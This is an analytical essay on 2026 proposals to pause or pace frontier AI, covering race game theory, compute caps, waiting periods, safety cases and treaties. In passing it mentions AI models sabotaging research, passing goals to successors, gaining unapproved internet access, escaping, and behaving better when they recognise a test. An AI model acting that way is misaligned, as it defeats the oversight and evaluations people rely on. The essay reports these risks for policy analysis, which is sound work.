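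Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry also objected. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

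Someone who expects China to race can cite all this, but the newspaper's complaint was about containing China, and Guo also said that everyone should work together on AI. ABC News reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. Such statements don't commit a government to anything, so they show only that China has not ruled out an agreement. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society, asks what cooperation would look like while the United States restricts China's access to advanced computing.

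Chip limits may lengthen the American lead, which gives the United States more time to slow down alone, but they also make an agreement with China harder. That trade may be worth making if making AI safe takes one more year, but not if it takes ten. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, but according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty. By November Amodei was applauding White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline is far less demanding than a joint slowdown, but it suggests that some cooperation on AI safety is possible between the two governments.

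### The "suicide region": why players race when all expect to lose

Slowing down works only if each side believes that the other will slow down too, as the security specialist John Strand says in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Without that belief, two governments may race even if both expect to end up worse off. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, shows how this can happen. In the model, two identical players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human mental work. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

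leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Here *V* is the value of safe AGI, *S* is the follower's share of it, π is the chance that the AGI is safe, *D* is each player's loss from a catastrophe, and *I* is the leader's investment. The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, is in both lines because a catastrophe would hit both players, whoever caused it. It therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following.

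Suppose safe AGI is worth 100, all of which goes to the leader, and leading requires an investment of 10. AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and otherwise causes a catastrophe worth −1,000 to each player. The leader expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower expects −200. Each player would rather lead, although both expected payoffs are negative. If the catastrophe is worth −10,000 instead, the expected payoffs are −1,930 and −2,000, so leading is still better by 70.

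Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, players start to race once AGI is worth more than 12.5, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deploying AGI is worthwhile in itself only if it is worth more than 262.5 with the smaller catastrophe, or 2,512.5 with the larger one. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive, because a country that holds its fire can expect to survive.

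The incentive is stronger if a player thinks its own system would be safer. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, leading has an extra benefit of 10% of *D*, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Among players who trust themselves more than their rivals, those who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry. Both players may believe they are the safer one, but at least one of them is wrong. Tan gives Amodei as an example of this reasoning. In his November essay, Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the strategy is to set an example that competitors will follow.

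The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy at the same moment and with the same risk. If nobody deploys, both players get 0, which is better than the −130 from racing. In the first example, a player should therefore race only if the chance that its rival would deploy is above 65%, because 65% of −200 is −130. With the larger catastrophe, the threshold rises to 96.5%. So when players are unsure what their rivals will do, a worse catastrophe gives them more reason to wait.

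The better choice also depends on timing. If the rival is a year behind and uses the year to raise the chance of safe AGI from 80% to 90%, the follower's expected payoff is −100, which is better than the leader's. Tan accepts that a leader can wait if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is far from AGI. But monitoring could also lead the trailing player to rush out an unsafe system when it sees that the leader is about to win. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that would fund ways to verify possible agreements. These would help each side judge what the other will do.

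The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so it cannot be evidence that a rival's lead would be catastrophic. With the numbers above, the suicide region would disappear if the follower received about 49% of the benefits. Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would work, because it would leave the payoffs unchanged.

None of this justifies racing. Someone who cared equally about both players would wait until AGI was worth 512.5. A government that believes it is in the suicide region has reason to want an agreement both sides can enforce, even if it also has reason to race until it gets one.

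### Would a pause ever end?

Others worry that if AI development stopped, nobody would restart it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) attributes AI progress to continuing improvements in computer chips and enormous growth in investment. Wolajacy argues that investment depends on momentum and that investors who lose confidence are hard to win back, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. Wolajacy's example is how easily a recent crisis around Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, frightened investors. Wolajacy also argues that everyone alive will die without superintelligence, and concludes that never building it would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

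Investment can fall quickly when markets are nervous, but that doesn't mean it would never return. In wolajacy's own account, chips would keep improving during the slump. If the price of computing halved every two years, a system that costs $100 billion to train today would cost $1 billion in a little over 13 years. The delay would be temporary, though long and deadly if AI could have cured most diseases.

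Earlier that month, Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, had compared this kind of fear to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She argues that society is unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say. She also thinks it strange to assume that people today are so much better able to act than later generations that they should make huge sacrifices to keep the decision for themselves.

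Grace's reply works well against the idea that people would lose interest, but less well against a ban that they chose to keep. Germany closed its reactors even though Germans still knew how to run them. But Germany was only one country, and Japan reopened many of its reactors while Belgium repealed its phase-out. Preventing superintelligence permanently would require every country able to build it to keep to the ban, even as chips became cheaper.

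Yudkowsky and Soares support a ban with no end date, yet in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* Yudkowsky denies that we must choose between gambling on AI now and never having its benefits. He says the alternative to rushing is "taking the time to do the job properly". This describes the pause he wants but does not show that governments would lift it once the job was done.

We can work out how likely a pause would have to be to become permanent for that risk to outweigh the added safety. Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of extinction and that a pause would cut this to 10%. To favour wolajacy's side, we can treat never building superintelligence as equal to extinction, though people would in fact go on living ordinary lives. Leaving aside deaths during the pause, the pause would still be worthwhile if the chance of its never ending was below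 about 11%. If it cut the risk only to 19%, the limit would be about 1.2%. Neither Grace's reply nor wolajacy's argument about investors includes a figure to compare with these limits.

### Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists about a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is that a pause might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. A commenter on the paper replies that a pause may have been too early in 2023 but is unlikely to be in 2026. Amodei likewise thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

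Researchers still disagreed in November 2026 about when to pause. Erdil thought it was too early, and on Patel's podcast he put the chance of a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration in AI research within three years at 10–20%. Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Decker saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. A pause that starts a year too early wastes time and goodwill, but one that starts a year too late may be useless. That favours starting early, unless governments will agree to pause only once.

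Bostrom also fears that a pause might be badly designed. Companies might spend their time meeting formal requirements instead of making AI safer, research might go underground or move to less cooperative states, and an exemption for national security might push it into the military. The same commenter replies that Bostrom is describing a failed pause. But governments that attempt a pause cannot be sure it will succeed, so its supporters have to count the chance of a bad one. Bostrom, however, gives no probabilities, and side effects are as easy to imagine here as they were in the memorandum on child support that Hirschman criticised. The military exemption is among the more worrying possibilities, since the governments best able to enforce a pause are also likely to want the exemption.

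Enforcing a pause might be dangerous if it required a powerful system of control. At a conference in November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training the most advanced systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Bostrom's critic points out that governments control nuclear materials and chemical weapons without totalitarian rule, and thinks that large data centres are no harder to control. This answer is reasonable if only large data centres can train dangerous systems. If better algorithms let smaller ones do it, inspectors would have to watch many more computers.

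Bostrom also worries that chips and algorithms would improve during a pause and cause a sudden leap when it ended. The critic answers that a real pause would stop those improvements too. But preventing people from inventing better algorithms would require far more surveillance than inspecting large buildings.

Finally, a pause might leave people exposed for longer to other threats that more advanced AI could reduce, such as pandemics or the misuse of existing AI. Amodei similarly says that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. The critic replies that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, so there is little reason to expect it to help.

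The size of this danger depends on the other threats. Suppose they carry a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year and safe superintelligence would halve it. If a launch has an 80% chance of success, a year's delay adds about 0.04 percentage points to the total risk. This is small, because a year's delay must already cut AI risk by 0.6 points to make up for deaths from ordinary causes. If the other threats carried a 2% chance a year, a year's delay would add 0.8 points, and the cut needed would more than double.

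### The seven tests

| Test | A rival gets there first | The pause never ends | The pause backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same plausibility threshold | Passes a modest one, if a lead could be decisive | Passes only a low one | Varies: bad rules are common, but a surveillance state is more speculative |
| Stated mechanism and size | Explains why countries race better than why losing is a catastrophe | Has a mechanism but no probability | Has many mechanisms and no sizes |
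| The restraint people have proposed | Strong against stopping alone, weak against a verified agreement | Strongest against a long worldwide halt | Depends on exemptions and enforcement |
| Other ways to avoid the harm | Often leaves out a pause that ends if talks fail | Leaves out public money for a restart | Leaves out better design |
| Whether going on would reduce the harm | Only if the winner can control its AI | Only if an early launch succeeds | Only if more advanced AI makes people safer |
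| Reversibility on both sides | A lost lead may be permanent, and extinction certainly is | Governments can restart research, though slowly | Governments can correct most mistakes, but not extinction |
| Same argument elsewhere | Would justify a rival in racing too | Would count against many temporary halts | Applies to going on as well |

Rushing can also produce bad rules, which is why the last entry for a pause that backfires matters. The OpenAI incident was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting a slowdown. A worse accident might lead frightened governments to write a stricter ban in a few days.

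Opponents of a pause also cannot simply add the three dangers together, because some of them conflict. If China would carry on during an American pause, superintelligence would still be built, and if all investors left, there would be fewer new chips to cause a sudden leap later. The race argument applies mainly to one country stopping alone, while the fear of a permanent halt applies mainly to a worldwide ban, so anyone who uses both should say which pause they oppose.

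## AI policies meant to guard against both dangers

Most proposals that AI companies and researchers discussed in late 2026 fall between one country stopping alone and a worldwide ban with no end date. They differ mainly in which work has to stop and what would allow it to start again.

### The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that pretraining will begin in January instead of November. The company will use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. No incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO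 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains those models without a live internet connection. Axios had reported a separate two-week pause in August, which covered some of the company's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

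Each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and outsiders cannot easily check either choice. One reader of Amodei's announcement wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would expose a fake pause. They might, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence that the pause was real.

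### Waiting periods before a new model helps with AI research

Amodei wants a law to stop AI models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

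Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The wait would give people time to find a flaw in a model before that model shapes the next one. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. Amodei's version restricts only research on capabilities, so a hospital or a drug company could use the new model in the meantime.

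A waiting period slows AI development without stopping it, because research continues with older models during the wait. It doesn't slow a rival who has no such rule. Each wait ends automatically, which addresses the fear of a permanent halt but means that the company may proceed even if nobody has shown that the model is safe. A freeze avoids this risk by barring any model above a chosen capability level from AI research, but somebody then has to decide when to lift it.

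The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that a 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. He supposes that models might need six more generations to become extremely dangerous. Even if each wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

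### Caps on computing power for AI research

One proposal is to cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts this share from 64% to 19%. The share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research with little effect on capabilities, such as some safety work, rises from 4% to 11%. The paper proposes a cap of 15%.

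To enforce it, each company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. This would also help answer the question about Anthropic's delay, because outsiders could see whether the computing power had gone into safety work or another stage of training.

Companies could cheat by mislabelling jobs. According to the web version of the proposal, the basic system could not withstand a determined effort to cheat, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%, or two fifths more than allowed. Even with honest labelling, the cap would restrict some safety research, because Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities at all toward the cap, even if it also improves safety.

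Under a cap, customers get more of the existing AI but wait longer for better models. This partly answers the complaint that restraint withholds benefits. The cap also leaves the chips in place, so a government could relax it if a rival came close. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can accept a slower pace because it has about nine times China's AI computing power.

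Lifland and colleagues propose a related rule that would require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share, so auditors would not need to judge whether each project was about safety. Regulators would adjust the percentages after measuring how fast models were improving.

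In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) find that caps on R&D compute are about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

### How much safety work would fit into the delay?

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long some of these measures would delay more powerful AI. Its figures for the first three are medians, and its figure for the cap is a rough estimate.

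| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | Begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period | Continues throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
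| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Begins in January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI research by AI systems becomes very fast |

Lifland stresses that the figures for the 60–90 day wait are very uncertain, and thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The group also favours a much greater slowdown, so it has a reason to find these measures inadequate. But the low figure for the pretraining delay is plausible, because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use the improvements in the postponed run.

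Fourteen days might be enough to test a new model for dangerous abilities and let outside evaluators check the results, but probably not to develop a new way of controlling it. Two months would also let a second team repeat the tests, and perhaps let the company correct a flaw and test again. Larsen and Dean are less hopeful than Amodei about what a year could achieve. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more lasting system of controls.

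A measure can allow a lot of safety work even if it barely delays dangerous AI. Anthropic's engineers have six weeks to protect the next model's weights before training starts, even if the wait delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Better protection reduces both dangers, since a thief could misuse a stolen model and a rival could use it to catch up. If the engineers finish in time, Anthropic will have gained a lot from a very short delay in capabilities. If they need six months, the company will have to delay training further or train a model it cannot protect.

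A short delay can also save lives overall even if it reduces the risk of extinction only slightly. If that risk is 20%, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, a two-month delay by 0.1 points, and a two-week delay by about 0.02 points. Deaths from disease are a serious objection to decades of delay, but a weak one to a short waiting period, unless safety researchers would learn almost nothing from it.

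Companies could also do more safety work without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that takes computing power from its customers and gives it to safety researchers, mostly early on. More capable systems arrive on the same dates, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk. The best rule tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. These results assume that extra computing power reliably produces safety knowledge. If researchers are short of ideas rather than chips, the gain will be smaller and time will matter more.

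### Thresholds tied to safety evidence

A threshold tied to safety evidence would stop only the models that fail to meet it, whereas waiting periods and caps slow safe and dangerous models alike. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares this approach with aviation, where regulators require technical tests and can ground an aircraft. In his November essay, he would also let the government block a model's training, or its use inside the company that developed it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

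*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a version of safety-case-based pacing in which a company has to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If independent auditors are not convinced, the company has to halt development until its evidence answers their concerns.

Westover doubts that anyone can yet make a sound safety case, even in theory, for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, so they might officially approve dangerous models. Westover lists as a smaller worry that auditors might demand evidence nobody can provide, which could let an adversary get ahead and would delay the benefits of AI.

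The rule might also take effect too late. Westover compares it to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. A thief could steal a model, or the methods for making it, before the company asked permission to use it. And if companies need approval only for deployment, they have a reason to keep models to themselves, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

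One way to discourage careless approvals is to keep companies liable for the harm they cause. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Liability gives companies a reason to look for risks that aren't on the auditors' checklist, but it cannot deter them from risking an accident that would leave nobody to sue.

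Lifland and colleagues nevertheless think that a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors, is probably the best system in the long run. They suggest, for example, requiring each company to keep the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster below 1% per month. But a company that stayed just below this limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year. Assessors would also find it very hard to tell a monthly risk of 0.5% from one of 2%.

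### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against SURA* (October 2026), the writer Scott Alexander criticises the idea that a careful AI company should stop on its own. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". His first choice is a global pause, preferably lasting decades. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the companies that take safety most seriously to stay ahead and pause together near the end of the race. They would "burn the lead", using the time they were ahead for alignment research and releasing superintelligence just before less careful rivals could.

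Alexander thinks the lead is most useful at the end because researchers could then study systems close to superintelligence. A company that stops earlier, with no plan for what to do if everyone else continues, gives up that opportunity and may gain nothing.

Three days later, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) that Alexander attacks the weakest version of the idea. In the better version he describes, one leading company stops training more capable models and perhaps also stops smaller-scale capabilities research. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with every competitor, and offers to refine it with others later. The company keeps its staff and moves them to alignment and product work. If its pause does not lead others to pause, it resumes training.

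This answers the complaint that a company would pause with no plan for what came next. But any time the company spends waiting for others is time it won't have at the end. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, calls it a "blunder" to halt progress and then resume in a worse position.

Whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on how likely others are to follow. Suppose that a mutual pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and that a failed attempt would use up lead time that could have cut it by one point at the end. The company should try if the chance of others following is above about 9%. If the lost time would have cut the risk by five points, the threshold rises to about 33%. Alexander and Irving can therefore share an aim and still disagree about when to stop.

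Irving and Alexander also disagree about what companies would agree to. Alexander thinks it is easier to persuade a company to pause on condition that others do. Irving disputes this because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which he thinks companies seldom do. But his own plan has the same problem later, when the company has to decide whether enough others have followed. The company could reduce the problem by announcing in advance, for example, that it will resume after three months unless two named competitors have stopped and let auditors in.

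In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Alexander's fallback. He argues that it amounts to the openly nationalist case for acceleration, since in both the "good guys" hurry to build dangerous AI before anyone worse does. This is the reasoning behind Tan's "saviour premium". In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander repeats that a mutual pause is his first choice and accepts that the careful companies might fail to arrange one among themselves.

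Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sides against Alexander but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they seem. Both sides want a global pause. A company could also try Irving's plan now and save part of its lead for Alexander's, if it set a short time limit on the first attempt.

### A verified international agreement

A pause by one company, or even one country, leaves everyone else free to continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose a worldwide agreement led by the United States and China. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere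 might gain a couple of years.

It would limit the total number of calculations used to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the computation that the upper limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, but the agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms would make models trained below the limit more capable over time.

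Governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would visit those facilities to see whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

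This answers the race argument better than a pause by one country, because each government could check on the other. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian control. They also say that the political will for it does not exist, and that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective.

The agreement would end when people could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. They cite a 2025 statement calling for "broad scientific consensus" and strong public support before anyone builds it. This condition is clearer than those in many bans, but scientists may never reach a consensus on the safety of something nobody has built.

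The loss of life during a halt would also become serious over decades. With 0.75% of people dying each year, about 20% of those alive today would be dead after 30 years. If launching now carried a 20% risk of extinction, a 30-year halt would lose about as many people alive today as it saved, even if it removed the risk completely. Unless medical progress reduces those deaths or future generations also count, supporters of a halt need either a shorter one or a higher estimate of the risk.

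### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest of these proposals in September 2026. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, companies would have to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules for reviewing it, and the bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

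The pause should end once the agency is working, but that could take years, as the guidance on assessing gene drives did. Having the pause expire on a set date unless Congress renewed it would guard against this. The summary gives no condition for lifting the ban, so even if researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, Congress would have to change the law before anyone could build it. Katja Grace thinks the stakes of stopping AI too much are minuscule compared with those of stopping it too little. Her view is easier to defend for the temporary pause than for a ban with no condition for lifting it.

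The bill may also cover more than its name suggests. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) summarizes it as banning systems that exceed human cognitive ability, as well as systems that "match" it across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A court might apply that to AI much weaker than the superintelligence people fear.

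An American law would not bind other countries. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but its domestic restrictions would apply even if those efforts failed. The race argument therefore applies more to this bill than to an agreement that starts with both countries. Cappelletti reports that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

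### Staged testing when competitors do not wait

A rule that moves AI from training to use inside the company that built it, then to a few customers and then to everyone would resemble the staged plan for gene drives, which includes points where the work can be stopped. Engineers can test an AI model thousands of times in a day, change it and test it again, while biologists have to wait for mosquitoes to breed and for malaria figures to change. Even a delay as short as 14 days can therefore be informative for AI.

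An AI company that stops development may lose its lead, whereas a biologist who stops a gene drive project after a bad cage experiment does not usually have to worry that someone else will release a more dangerous mosquito next month. The company therefore needs either a rule that binds its competitors or a limit on how long it will wait for them to stop. Audits make both easier by showing whether competitors have stopped.

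The early stages of AI development are also less safe. OpenAI's research model gained internet access before any customer had used it, and an escaped or stolen copy could spread beyond the company's control. Unlike a gene-drive mosquito, a capable model might also recognise a test and behave better during it than afterwards. A regulator who checks AI only before release therefore checks too late. Some safety checks have to come before training begins, as Anthropic's work on protecting its weights does, and others before a company uses the model in its own research.
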